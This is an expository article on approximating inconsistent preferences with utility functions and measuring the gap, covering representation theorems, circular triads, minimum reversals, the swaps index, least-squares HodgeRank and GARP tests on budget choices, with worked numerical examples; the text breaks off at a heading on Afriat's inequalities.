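# Approximating inconsistent preferences with a single utility function, and measuring the gap

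## Preferences, utility functions and the reports that test them

A utility function assigns a number to every option so that an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) always prefers the option with the higher number. Economists use utility functions to predict purchases and to judge whether a change leaves people better off. Decision theorists use them to work out which gambles a person should take. But a utility function exists only when the agent's preferences obey certain axioms, and people's preferences often violate them. Researchers therefore ask when a single function is still a good approximation, and how to measure the gap between it and the actual preferences.

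A very small conflict is enough to rule out an exact fit. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A. Write u for her supposed utility function:

A over B and B over C require u(A) > u(B) > u(C), so u(A) > u(C).

C over A requires u(C) > u(A).

The second line contradicts the first, so a utility function can fit any two of her answers but not all three. Her answers form a cycle, a chain of preferences that returns to its start. Each answer is a preference report, meaning any recorded answer or choice that a researcher takes as evidence of which option someone prefers, or by how much.

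### Rankings and numbers

Someone who prefers X to Y considers X better or more choice-worthy. Some economists identify preference with choice itself, while most philosophers think of it as a judgement that explains choice. On either view, a utility function can represent an agent's preferences only if they satisfy two axioms, completeness and transitivity. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and the same is true with "finds at least as good as" in place of "prefers".

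Critics dispute both completeness and transitivity. Many people could not say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda, and it is hard to see why rationality should require them to have a preference. A buyer might also violate transitivity without making a careless mistake, by preferring car A to B for its speed, B to C for its safety, and C to A for its looks. The philosopher John Broome replies that a fully described car cannot become more or less desirable merely because it is compared with a different car.

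There is also a practical argument for transitivity. Suppose the stamp collector will pay 10 cents for any exchange she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with A again, 30 cents poorer. Decision theorists call this a money pump. It works only if she keeps paying no matter how many times she has gone through the cycle, and a real collector would presumably stop.

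For a finite set of options the two axioms are all that is needed: an agent's preferences have a utility function exactly when they are complete and transitive. This is the simplest representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying stated axioms can be described by a utility function of a stated form. One direction is immediate, because numbers are themselves complete and transitive in their order. For the other, give each option a number equal to how many options in the set it is at least as good as, itself included. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X is also at least as good as everything Y matches or beats, so X's count is no lower than Y's. If X is strictly better, X's count also includes X itself, which Y's count leaves out, so X's number is higher. By completeness every pair of options falls under one of these cases. (With infinitely many options a further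 condition is necessary. An agent who ranks bundles by the amount of one good, and looks at a second good only to break ties, has complete and transitive preferences but no utility function if the amounts can vary continuously.)

The economist Mark Dean, in *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, proves the same result by adding one option at a time, and illustrates it with snacks. If someone picks Jaffa Cakes over Kit Kats and Kit Kats over Lays crisps, a utility function can assign the three snacks the values 3, 2 and 1. The values 100,000, −1 and −2 fit those choices equally well. Such a utility function is ordinal, meaning that only the order of its numbers matters, so any transformation that keeps the order gives another function that fits. Dean remarks that it would be pointless to design a test of whether Kit Kats have twice the utility of Lays.

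Comparing gambles requires averaging the utilities of their outcomes, but averages of ordinal utilities are not meaningful because only the order of the numbers matters. For example, an even chance of options with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of options with utilities 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four options in the same order, but it raises the second average to 5 and reverses the comparison. A cardinal utility function avoids this because the relative sizes of its differences also carry meaning, as with temperatures in Celsius. Its zero point and unit are still arbitrary.

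### Gambles

Gambles are also the usual way to measure cardinal utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are varied until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. On a scale where Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, which is the same information in other units. These numbers can't be compared between people, because a second traveller might give identical answers but love Cardiff, while the first only finds it the least bad option.

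This procedure assumes that the traveller values a gamble by its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s which preferences justify this assumption. They must satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity holds if, for any option ranked between a better and a worse one, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good as that option. Independence holds if mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. If the traveller prefers Bangkok to an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, she must still prefer it when a coin toss first decides whether she travels at all. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is that preferences over gambles satisfy these four axioms exactly when the agent can be represented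 as maximising the expected value of some utility function on the outcomes. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem does not settle whether the function corresponds to anything in the agent's mind, which is disputed.

Most decisions come without stated probabilities. A walker deciding whether to take an umbrella, for example, has only her own view of the chance of rain. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem applies to such decisions. It concerns preferences over acts, where an act's outcome depends on the state of the world. If an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, there is a unique set of probabilities and a cardinal utility function such that she prefers the act with the higher expected utility. This is called subjective expected utility because the probabilities are the agent's own, derived from her preferences along with the utilities. For instance,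 if she would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize, we can infer that she thinks heads is more likely.

### Four kinds of preference report

The theorems apply to an agent's complete preferences, which nobody observes. Researchers collect reports instead, and what they can learn depends on the kind of report.

Comparisons ("A or B?") and choices from menus reveal only how someone ranks the options. Dean gives two conditions under which choices from every possible menu fit a utility function. Someone who picks an option from a large menu must also pick it from any smaller menu that still contains it. And if she would take either X or Y from a small menu, she must be willing to take X from any larger menu from which she would take Y. A diner breaks the first condition if he orders steak tartare when the menu also lists chicken and frogs' legs, but orders chicken when the frogs'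 legs are gone. His choices may be sensible, since frogs' legs suggest a kitchen that can be trusted with raw beef. They look inconsistent only if steak tartare from a kitchen that serves frogs' legs is treated as the same option as steak tartare from one that doesn't. Experimenters who require a choice every time also guarantee that the answers satisfy completeness, and they cannot tell which answers reflect a preference and which are arbitrary.

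Stated amounts, such as prices, ratings and probabilities like the traveller's 3/4, carry more information. Experimenters often obtain them with a price list, a column of choices between a fixed option and a rising sum of money. The row where the participant switches shows roughly which sum she finds as good as the fixed option. Stated amounts measure strength of preference only under further assumptions. The 3/4 is a utility only if the traveller values gambles by expected utility, and sums of money track utility differences only if each extra dollar is worth as much to the person as the last.

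In a budget choice, the agent divides a fixed sum between goods at given prices. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China made 22 such choices each. For each choice, the participant split 100 tokens between two accounts that converted tokens into cash at different rates, and chance determined which account paid out. Choosing a split is evidence that the participant liked it at least as much as any other she could have afforded, so a single choice yields many comparisons. These comparisons conflict if a chain of them ranks one bundle of goods at least as high as another, but the agent bought the second bundle when the first was strictly cheaper. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such conflicts. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP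 exactly when some continuous utility function that rises with every good fits them all.

Budget choices test very little if the budgets do not cross. When prices stay in proportion and only income changes, no two purchases that use up the budget can conflict, so even random spending passes. The test then has no power, which is the chance of detecting choices made without any utility function. Purchases outside the laboratory are also harder to test because wants change. A household that buys more meat in winter and more vegetables in summer may look inconsistent to a test that assumes one fixed preference.

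Repeated choices show how steady an answer is. If a person picks A over B in 60 of 100 trials, concluding that she has a slight preference for A requires an assumption about the noise in her choices. Suppose B is better for her by 1 on average, but her valuation fluctuates from trial to trial. The fluctuation favours A by 2 in 60% of trials and B by 3 in the other 40%. These fluctuations average out to zero, but she chooses A 60% of the time even though its average utility is lower. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) points out that choice frequencies cannot reveal preferences without assumptions about the distribution of the noise, and shows that data on response times can sometimes replace those assumptions.

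### What "approximately consistent" can mean

Any of these reports will usually fail an exact test. Dean (2015) complains in *Testing for Rationality* that a single inconsistency makes a whole data set fail, and almost every real data set contains one. In *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, Varian (1990) considered exact maximisation an uninteresting hypothesis anyway, since nearly maximising is just as good for most purposes. However, "nearly" has at least four meanings.

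It can mean that few reports need changing. The Houtman-Maks index, which *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) defines for purchases, is based on the fewest observations a researcher must discard for the rest to fit a utility function. For the stamp collector, that is one report in three. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester refine the idea for menus by looking for the ranking that needs the fewest swaps. Choosing the second-best item counts as one swap, and choosing the worst of ten counts as nine.

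Another test measures how much a researcher would have to change amounts of money or probabilities to remove the conflicts. For budget choices, the standard measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), the largest fraction of every budget that can be kept while the choices satisfy GARP. At 0.95, a purchase counts as showing a preference only over bundles that are at least 5% cheaper. For gambles, the researcher can adjust a probability. In one well-known model of the common ratio pattern, a frequent violation of independence, a change of two percentage points is enough to remove the conflict.

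Closeness can also mean that the numbers themselves are near those of an exact representation. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, start from preferences over gambles that are complete and transitive but violate independence slightly. Such preferences have a utility function u, though not one of the expected-utility form. They look for a nearby expected-utility function v and measure the largest gap between u and v over all gambles. Both functions must run from 0 to 1 and agree on outcomes that are certain. Without a fixed scale, the size of the gap would be meaningless, because dividing both functions by a thousand would also divide the gap by a thousand without changing any preference. A similar comparison is possible when people report how strongly they prefer one option to another. If someone rates A 10 points above B, B 10 above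 C, and A only 17 above C, no set of scores fits all three reports, but scores of 18 for A, 9 for B and 0 for C miss each report by one point.

Finally, it may be that little is lost by acting on the fitted function. Varian compares what a consumer spent with the least she could have spent, at the same prices, to reach the same level of the fitted utility function. He suggests 5% as a reasonable limit for a small departure. Closeness of numbers guarantees a small loss in this general sense. Suppose u and v never differ by more than δ, and let x be the best option according to u and y the best according to v. Then

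u(y) ≥ v(y) − δ ≥ v(x) − δ ≥ u(x) − 2δ,

so whoever picks y in place of x gives up at most 2δ. The converse fails, since two functions can agree on the best option and differ widely about the rest.

The four meanings can disagree, even on very small data sets. Dean imagines two shoppers who each spend 10 a day on two goods. Both goods cost 2 on Monday, while on Tuesday the first good costs 3 and the second costs 1. On Monday the first shopper buys 1 unit of the first good and 4 of the second, and the second shopper buys 2 and 3. On Tuesday both buy 3 and 1. Each shopper violates GARP, and discarding one day's purchase removes the conflict. But at Tuesday's prices the first shopper's Monday bundle would have cost 7 and the second's 9, so they passed up savings of 3 and 1 respectively. The two shoppers are therefore equally inconsistent when measured by the number of purchases discarded, but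 not when measured in money.

Conversely, two people can have the same CCEI even though one must discard more purchases than the other to fit a utility function. Echenique (2021) gives an example in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*. Alice follows one preference in nine periods out of ten and a very different one in the tenth, while Bob switches between the same two preferences every period. Alice's purchases fit a utility function after one is discarded, but Bob has to lose five. Both have a CCEI of 0.8 because the index depends on the worst conflict, which is the same for both.

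The loss can be small even when many predictions are wrong. A shopper who switches at random between two equally priced and almost equally good brands of tea will contradict any ranking of them about half the time, but she loses almost nothing by doing so. A researcher should therefore look at the count of wrong predictions when forecasting her next purchase, and at the loss when shopping on her behalf.

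## Finding the ranking or scale closest to inconsistent comparisons

Wrong predictions are easiest to count when the reports are comparisons. Suppose someone compares every pair in a set of options once and picks a winner each time. Mathematicians call the results a tournament, after competitions in which everyone plays everyone else. If the answers contain no cycle, they form a ranking. If they do, a researcher can ask how far they are from a ranking and which ranking is nearest.

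### Circular triads

In *On the method of paired comparisons*, Kendall and Babington Smith (1940) counted circular triads, which are sets of three options where someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The three comparisons in a set have eight possible outcomes, two of which are circular. When every pair is compared, longer cycles need no separate count because each contains a circular triad. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. If she chose C over A, then A, B and C form a circular triad. If she chose A over C, then A, C and D do.

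The number of circular triads depends only on how often each option wins. In a triad that is not circular, exactly one option beats the other two. An option with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triads, one for each pair of options it beats. With n options there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triads in all, so

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all options.

*Extension of Hyperspace Selections* (2023) gives this formula and the maximum number of circular triads, which is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the number of circular triads to that maximum. It equals 1 for a ranking and 0 when the comparisons are as circular as possible.

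Suppose a person's comparisons of ten options all fit a ranking from 1 to 10, except that she reports preferring option 10 to option 1. Option 1 then has 8 wins instead of 9, and option 10 has 1 instead of 0. The wins are 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which gives 112 triads that are not circular. The other 8 of the 120 triads are circular, out of a possible 40, so the coefficient is 0.8. All eight result from that one answer, because option 1 beats each of options 2 to 9, each of those beats option 10, and option 10 beats option 1.

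In general, reversing one answer in a perfect ranking creates a circular triad for every option ranked between the two being compared, so reversing the answer for two neighbours creates none. If she had reported preferring option 5 to option 4, her answers would still form a perfect ranking, with those two in the other order. Consistent answers may therefore still contain mistakes, and the mistakes people are most likely to make, between options they value almost equally, are the hardest to detect.

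Pure guessing is much easier to detect. When answers are random, a quarter of all triads are circular on average. With ten options, that is 30 of the 120 triads, so someone with no preferences has an expected coefficient of 0.25, not 0. Ten options form 45 pairs, which allow 2⁴⁵ possible sets of answers. Only about 3.6 million of these are rankings, so the chance that random answers contain no cycle is about one in ten million.

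### The fewest reversals

A single odd answer produced eight circular triads, which seems too harsh a score for a person whose other 44 answers all fit one ranking. An alternative is to count the minimum number of answers a researcher must reverse to reach a ranking, which is 1 in this example. *On the Boolean dimension of a graph and other related parameters* (2021) traces this measure to a 1961 paper by Slater.

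The two measures can rank people's consistency differently. Suppose a second person also ranks ten options, but prefers 3 to 1, 6 to 4 and 9 to 7. She has three circular triads, one for each odd answer, and her coefficient of 0.925 is better than the first person's 0.8. But those triads have no pair in common, so she needs three reversals, which makes her less consistent than the first person by that measure. The count of reversals is better for a researcher who suspects occasional slips of the finger, since a slip counts the same whichever pair it affects. Circular triads are more informative if confusing the best and worst options is worse than confusing near neighbours.

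Making a set of pairwise answers fit a ranking never requires reversing more than half of them, because if a ranking contradicts more than half the answers, the opposite ranking contradicts less than half. When the answers are random and there are many options, the fewest reversals needed is close to half the answers, as *All feedback arc sets of a random Turán tournament* (2021) notes. With few options it is well below half, and a researcher has to simulate random answers to know what to expect.

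When people answer each question several times, it makes sense to give more weight to the more lopsided results, as Kemeny's rule does when combining votes. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (Lampis, 2021) describes Slater's method as Kemeny's with the margins of victory ignored. Suppose someone prefers A to B in 9 trials out of 10, B to C in 8, and C to A in 6. The majority answers form a cycle, and three rankings tie under Slater's method because each reverses one majority answer. Kemeny's rule selects ABC because it contradicts only 9 of the 30 answers, while CAB contradicts 13 and BCA contradicts 15.

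Finding the best ranking is easy for three options but hard in general. A computer can check all 3.6 million rankings of ten options, but twenty options have more than 2 × 10¹⁸. A better method builds up from small sets. To find the best ranking of a set, the program tries each member in last place, below the best ranking already found for the remaining members. Twenty options have only about a million subsets, but each added option doubles that number. Alon (2006) and, separately, Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo (2007) proved that finding the fewest reversals is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also provide fast solutions to a huge class of other problems with no known fast solution.

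Deciding whether a given option comes top in some closest ranking is even harder, under standard assumptions. Lampis proved this even when the records come from majority votes among seven people with consistent rankings. The result also applies to one person who judges options on seven criteria and prefers whichever of two options wins on more of them.

Circular triads are quick to count, and their number sets lower and upper limits on the number of reversals needed, which is slower to find. Every circular triad must contain at least one reversed pair, and a pair belongs to only n − 2 triads, so t circular triads require at least t/(n − 2) reversals. They require at most t, which follows from a step in a proof in *Unavoidable patterns* (Fox and Sudakov, 2008). We pick any option, place everything that beats it above it and everything it beats below it, and reverse each answer in which a lower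 option beats an upper one. Every such answer forms a circular triad with the chosen option. We then repeat the procedure within the upper group and within the lower group. No triad causes more than one reversal, so there are at most t reversals.

With ten options, a person with eight circular triads needs between one and eight reversals. The person who preferred option 10 to option 1 needs only one, while the person with three odd answers needs the maximum for her number of triads. Fox and Sudakov also prove an upper limit of 27√(nt) and show that no formula can improve on it by more than a constant factor. But they did not try to make the 27 small, and their limit is tighter than simpler ones only with about 2,900 options or more.

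Circular triads that have no pair in common each need their own reversal, so the number of them is a lower limit on the reversals needed. If a researcher has a ranking that contradicts three answers, and can point to three circular triads with no pair in common, then no ranking does better. *The Parameterized Complexity of Packing Arc-Disjoint Cycles in Tournaments* (2018) proves that if a record contains at most p such triads at once, then 6p reversals are enough, however many options there are.

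### Choices from larger menus

The swaps index of Apesteguia and Ballester extends the count of reversals to menus with more than two options. For a given ranking, the researcher counts the options on each menu that rank above the one the person chose, then averages these counts over all the person's choices. The index is the smallest average that any ranking gives. Apesteguia and Ballester call the ranking that gives it the swaps ranking, and also propose it as a guide to welfare. If every menu has two options, the count for each choice is 0 or 1, and the method reduces to Kemeny's rule.

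Suppose a person makes 100 choices. She chooses X from {X, Y} 45 times, Y from {Y, Z} 45 times, Y from {X, Y, Z} 5 times, and Z from {X, Z} 5 times. The ranking XYZ requires one swap for each of the last ten choices, an average of 0.1 over all 100. Any other ranking puts Y above X or Z above Y, so it requires at least 45 swaps. XYZ is therefore the swaps ranking, even though she never chose X when Z was available. The evidence for ranking X above Z is indirect, coming from the 45 choices of X over Y and the 45 choices of Y over Z.

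Apesteguia and Ballester show that only the swaps index and its multiples satisfy seven axioms. The index must be zero exactly when some ranking explains every choice. Small changes in how often each choice occurs must change it only slightly, and relabelling the options must leave it the same. Merging two records must never give a lower value than the weighted average of their separate values, because choices that are consistent within each record may conflict across them. The possible records must divide into as many groups as there are rankings, with the index linear within each group, so that mistakes add up. The last two axioms concern a rare mistake in an otherwise consistent record. The amount it adds to the index must depend only on how the person ranks the options on that menu, and a mistake on a large menu must add as much as two mistakes on smaller menus that share only the chosen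 option and together make up the large one. For example, ordering the worst of three dishes adds as much as choosing it over one of the better dishes on one occasion and over the other on another.

The axiom about splitting menus is the reason for counting options. The Houtman-Maks index satisfies the other six axioms, but it counts choosing the worst of ten dishes as one mistake, the same as choosing the second best. But a choice that counts as nine swaps may do the person almost no harm, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one option is than another. A researcher who has this information from another source, such as prices, can weight each pair of options separately, though the index then depends on how the options are labelled.

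The swaps index can recover a person's true ranking from choices that contain errors if, for any two options, she chooses the better one at least as often as the worse one over all the menus that contain both. She must also choose it strictly more often if the two ever appear as a menu of their own. Any wrong ranking has two neighbours in the wrong order. Exchanging them affects the number of swaps only for choices of one of the two from menus that contain both. Since she chose the better one at least as often from those menus, the total does not rise. Repeating this step leads to the true ranking, so no ranking has a lower total. If every possible menu occurs in the data, every other ranking has a higher total.

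Several standard models of error satisfy the condition. In one, the person adds independent random noise to each option's utility before choosing. In another, she usually picks the best option but occasionally picks one of the others, each with equal probability. The condition fails if she overlooks some options more than others. Suppose a diner's favourite dish is on the back of the menu, and she turns the menu over on only 30% of her visits. She will order her second favourite on the other 70%, and the swaps index will rank that dish first. More data from the same menu would not correct this, because the error is systematic.

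Apesteguia and Ballester calculated the swaps index for 128 children and young adults who had each chosen bundles of two goods from 11 menus. The choices of 70 participants fitted a ranking exactly. Counting swaps ordered the other 58 almost the same way as counting discarded choices, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The two counts did order some participants differently. One participant's choices became consistent after two removals but needed five swaps, while another's needed three removals or three swaps. The correlation between the swaps index and the inefficiency that the CCEI measures was only 0.51.

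In an ordinary budget choice, a person can afford infinitely many bundles, so the ones better than her choice can't be counted. Lu and Netzer (2023), in *The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice*, follow a suggestion by Apesteguia and Ballester and measure the volume of the better bundles, which is an area when there are two goods. Suppose a shopper has 10 to spend on two goods that each cost 1, and a unit of the second good is worth twice as much to her as a unit of the first. The bundles she can afford form a triangle with an area of 50. Her best choice is to spend everything on the second good, but she buys 4 units of the first and 6 of the second. The affordable bundles she would have liked better form a smaller triangle with an area of 4.

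Lu and Netzer prove that completely random choices from the whole triangle do not favour any preference over another. Whatever someone's preferences are, the bundles better than a randomly chosen one cover half the triangle on average, because there is a one-half chance that a second random bundle is better than the first. Adding such noise to otherwise perfect choices therefore leaves the true preference with the lowest score.

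Their general condition for recovering the true preference is stricter than the one for finite menus, which only required better options to be at least as likely as worse ones on average. Now this must hold within every budget, and any particular bundle that a shopper picks with positive probability must be one of her best. This rules out a plausible kind of error, in which she understands that leaving money unspent is wasteful and makes mistakes only about how to divide it. Her choices then all lie on the edge of the budget triangle, which systematically distorts the swaps ranking. The supermarket customers in China could only make errors of this kind, since every split used all their tokens. Lu and Netzer suggest that in such cases it may help to treat the edge itself as the set of options and measure lengths along it.

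### Indifference with a threshold

The methods so far require a person to pick a winner in every comparison. If she can also answer "no preference", the obvious approach is to look for a ranking that allows ties. *The Bidirectionality-Preserving Feedback Arc Set Problem* (2026) extends Slater's method this way, sorting the options into ranked groups with as few reversals as possible. But such ties assume that indifference is transitive, and there is a well-known reason to doubt that.

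The psychologist R. Duncan Luce argued in 1956 that people often cannot tell similar options apart. For example, someone who likes sweet coffee but cannot taste a difference of less than 1.5 grams of sugar would be indifferent between cups with 0 and 1 grams, 1 and 2, and 2 and 3, but would prefer 2 to 0, 3 to 1 and 3 to 0. No ordinary utility function fits these preferences, because the three indifferences would require all four cups to have the same utility. A utility function with a threshold does fit them if each cup's utility is its grams of sugar and she prefers one cup to another exactly when its utility is at least 1.5 higher.

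Luce called preferences with this structure semiorders. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that on a finite set of options, a threshold representation exists exactly when a person's preferences satisfy three conditions. First, she never prefers an option to itself. Second, if she prefers A to B and C to D, she must also prefer A to D or C to B. Third, if she prefers A to B and B to C, then for any other option D she must prefer A to D or D to C. The third condition is necessary because A is more than two thresholds above C, so D cannot be within one threshold of both. A person with those preferences who is indifferent between D and each of the other three options would violate it.

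Someone with a semiorder can look inconsistent because an experimenter does not accept "no preference" as an answer. If the coffee drinker has to choose between the cups with 0, 1 and 2 grams, she always prefers 2 to 0 but guesses in the other two comparisons. She has a one-in-four chance of picking 0 over 1 and 1 over 2, which completes a circular triad. A researcher who finds that nearly all the circular triads involve options that are close together should consider a threshold before concluding that the person has no stable utility function.

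### Strengths of preference

If people also report how strongly they prefer one option to another, the aim is to find a scale and not only a ranking. Write d(A, B) for the amount by which someone prefers A to B, with a negative number if she prefers B. A set of scores s fits her reports exactly if s(A) − s(B) = d(A, B) for every pair. When no scores do this, the usual approach is least squares, which means choosing the scores that minimise the sum of

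(s(A) − s(B) − d(A, B))²

over all pairs. Kaiser and Serlin, in *Contributions to the Method of Paired Comparisons*, used this method to rate university football teams, and gave a measure of how well the scores fit. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed it into a fuller analysis of where the inconsistencies lie, which researchers call HodgeRank.

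When the person has compared all n options with one another, the solution is simple. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For A this means that

n × s(A) − the sum of all the scores = the sum of d(A, X) over every other option X.

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the differences between them, so we can make the scores sum to zero. Then s(A) is the sum of A's reported margins divided by n.

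Suppose someone prefers A to B by 3, B to C by 2, and A to C by 4. The scores are (3 + 4)/3 = 7/3 for A, (−3 + 2)/3 = −1/3 for B, and (−2 − 4)/3 = −2 for C. If she instead prefers C to A by 1 and her other two preferences stay the same, the scores become 2/3 for A and −1/3 for both B and C.

| Comparison | Nearly consistent report | Fitted difference | Cyclic report | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
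| A over B | 3 | 2.67 | 3 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1.67 | 2 | 0 |
| A over C | 4 | 4.33 | −1 | 1 |

In the nearly consistent case, the squares of the reports add up to 9 + 4 + 16 = 29. Each fitted difference misses its report by 1/3, so the squared misses add up to 1/3, and the scores explain 98.9% of the squared differences. In the cyclic case, the squares of the reports add up to 14. Each miss is 2, so the squared misses add up to 12, and the scores explain only 14.3%. These scores make B and C equal, although she reported a clear preference for B, and put A above C, although she reported the opposite.

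The misses come from the cycle sum, which is the total of the reports going from A to B to C and back to A. If the reports came from a utility function, they would cancel and the cycle sum would be zero. It is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 in the nearly consistent case and 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 in the cyclic case. Least squares divides the cycle sum equally among the three comparisons, which gives misses of 1/3 and 2.

Jiang and colleagues compare this to currency trading. If a trader can change dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars at a profit, then no set of prices fits all three exchange rates. If every pair of currencies has a rate and no three-way trade makes a profit, then consistent prices exist. Likewise, if every pair of options has a report and the reports around every cycle of three options sum to zero, we can pick any option Z, and the scores s(A) = d(A, Z) fit all the reports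 exactly.

For n options with all pairs compared, the sum of the squared misses equals the sum of the squared cycle sums divided by n. A given percentage explained by the scores means much more when there are many options. If the reports are independent random noise, the scores still explain an average share of 2/n, because there are n − 1 free scores to fit n(n − 1)/2 reports. That average is 67% with three options and 20% with ten, so 14.3% with three options is far lower than noise would usually produce.

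Strengths can be inconsistent even if the ranking is not. Suppose someone prefers A to B by 1, A to C by 1, and B to C by 10. There is no cycle, and A is preferred to both B and C. But the least-squares scores are 3 for B, 2/3 for A and −11/3 for C, so B comes first because its large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Whether this is an improvement depends on how far we trust the numbers. If the 10 reflects a real difference in strength, then the person's reports about A are probably wrong. If they use large numbers carelessly, it would be better to keep only which option they prefer in each pair.

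The opposite mistake is to apply least squares to answers that contain no strengths. If we record each win as 1, ten options in perfect order still have a cycle sum of 1 in every triad (1 + 1 − 1), and the scores explain only 73% of the sum of squares. The answers are consistent, but ten scores cannot differ by exactly 1 in every pair. With the answer between options 1 and 10 reversed, the share drops to 59%. Scores fitted this way depend only on the number of wins, so options 1 and 2 tie with 8 wins each, although reversing the one odd answer would restore the original order.

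Least squares is also sensitive to a single badly wrong report. Suppose five of the six reports about four options fit a scale exactly, and the sixth is wrong by 8. The fitted difference for that pair will be wrong by 4, because least squares shifts the scores of both options to reduce the largest miss. Jiang and colleagues discuss minimising the sum of the absolute misses instead. In this example, that method recovers the correct scores and leaves the whole error in the faulty report.

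### Missing comparisons

With many options, few people will compare every pair. Least squares still works if a chain of comparisons connects every pair of options. Each option's score is the average of the scores its comparisons imply. For example, if the person prefers A to B by 3 and B has a score of 5, that comparison implies a score of 8 for A. The scores of n options are the solution to n linear equations, which takes at most on the order of n³ steps to find. This makes least squares much more practical than searching for the ranking with the fewest reversals.

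But a check of triads can miss inconsistencies when some comparisons are missing. Suppose someone compares four options only in a ring, and prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, each by 1. She hasn't compared all three pairs in any set of three options, so the check finds no circular triads. Yet her reports sum to 4 around the ring, the fitted scores are all equal, and they explain none of her reports. Jiang and colleagues split what the scores leave unexplained into a part that comes from cycles of three and a "harmonic" part that comes from longer loops like this one. If every pair has a report, the harmonic part is always zero.

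If most of the inconsistency comes from triads, the order of similar options may be unreliable while the broad order is sound. Jiang and colleagues imagine food lovers who cannot agree how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. A large harmonic part is more worrying because the broad order then depends on which chain of comparisons one follows.

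Jiang and colleagues also show how to find the unreliable comparisons in real data, using Netflix customers' ratings of six films. For each pair of films, they took the customers who had rated both in the same month and subtracted the share who preferred one film from the share who preferred the other. The fitted scores left 30% of the squared differences unexplained. To find which part of the order might be unreliable, they divided each triad's cycle sum equally among its three comparisons and compared the result with the fitted differences. In two triads containing both *Witness* and *October Sky*, the inconsistency was about four times as large as the fitted difference between those two films. Their order does depend on the method. *October Sky* has the higher average rating, but *Witness* ranks higher when the scores are fitted to the average differences between ratings by the same customer.

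## Measuring inconsistency in choices made on a budget

Purchases also imply comparisons, and prices show how much money was at stake in each. Suppose that on Monday apples cost 2 a kilo and pears cost 1, and a shopper buys 4 kilos of apples and 2 of pears, written (4, 2). On Tuesday apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and she buys (2, 4). She spends 10 each day, but (2, 4) would have cost only 8 on Monday, and (4, 2) only 8 on Tuesday.

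### What a purchase reveals

Suppose the shopper always prefers more fruit and chose the best bundle she could afford on Monday. Then she likes (4, 2) at least as much as every bundle that cost 10 or less, and strictly more than every bundle that cost less than 10. If (2, 4) were just as good, she could have bought it, spent the remaining 2 on more fruit, and ended up better off. Monday's purchase therefore reveals that she prefers (4, 2) to (2, 4). By the same reasoning, Tuesday's purchase reveals the opposite.

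This argument assumes that she wants more. Without that assumption, a function that gives every bundle the same utility would fit any purchases. The argument also assumes that she can use the money she saves. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give the example of a consumer who can buy only whole units. She buys one unit of the first good when it costs 3 and the second costs 2, and one unit of the second good when the prices are reversed. Each time the other good was cheaper, so her purchases conflict. But if she has 3 to spend, she can never afford more than one unit, and if she likes both goods equally, she has done as well as she could. The same purchases would be a mistake if she could have spent the savings on something else.

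GARP rules out conflicts like the fruit shopper's, and a computer can test it in three steps:

1. For every pair of purchases, record that bundle A is revealed preferred to bundle B if B cost no more than A when the person bought A.
2. Extend the record along chains. If A is revealed preferred to B and B to C, add that A is revealed preferred to C, and continue until there is nothing left to add.
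3. Look for a pair where A is revealed preferred to B, but A cost strictly less than B when the person bought B. Any such pair violates GARP.

For the second step, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, point to the Floyd-Warshall algorithm. It takes each purchase in turn as a middle link and checks every pair of purchases for a chain through it. This takes about n³ checks for n purchases. For 25 purchases, that is 15,625 checks, which a computer finishes almost instantly. For the fruit shopper, the first step already records a preference in both directions, and the third step finds the contradiction.

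Dziewulski and colleagues note that with only two goods, if no two purchases contradict each other directly, longer chains contain no contradictions either, so checking pairs is enough. The supermarket customers in southern China divided their tokens between two accounts, so a researcher could test each customer's 22 choices by checking 231 pairs. With three or more goods, purchases can pass every pairwise check and still violate GARP.

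### Afriat's inequalities

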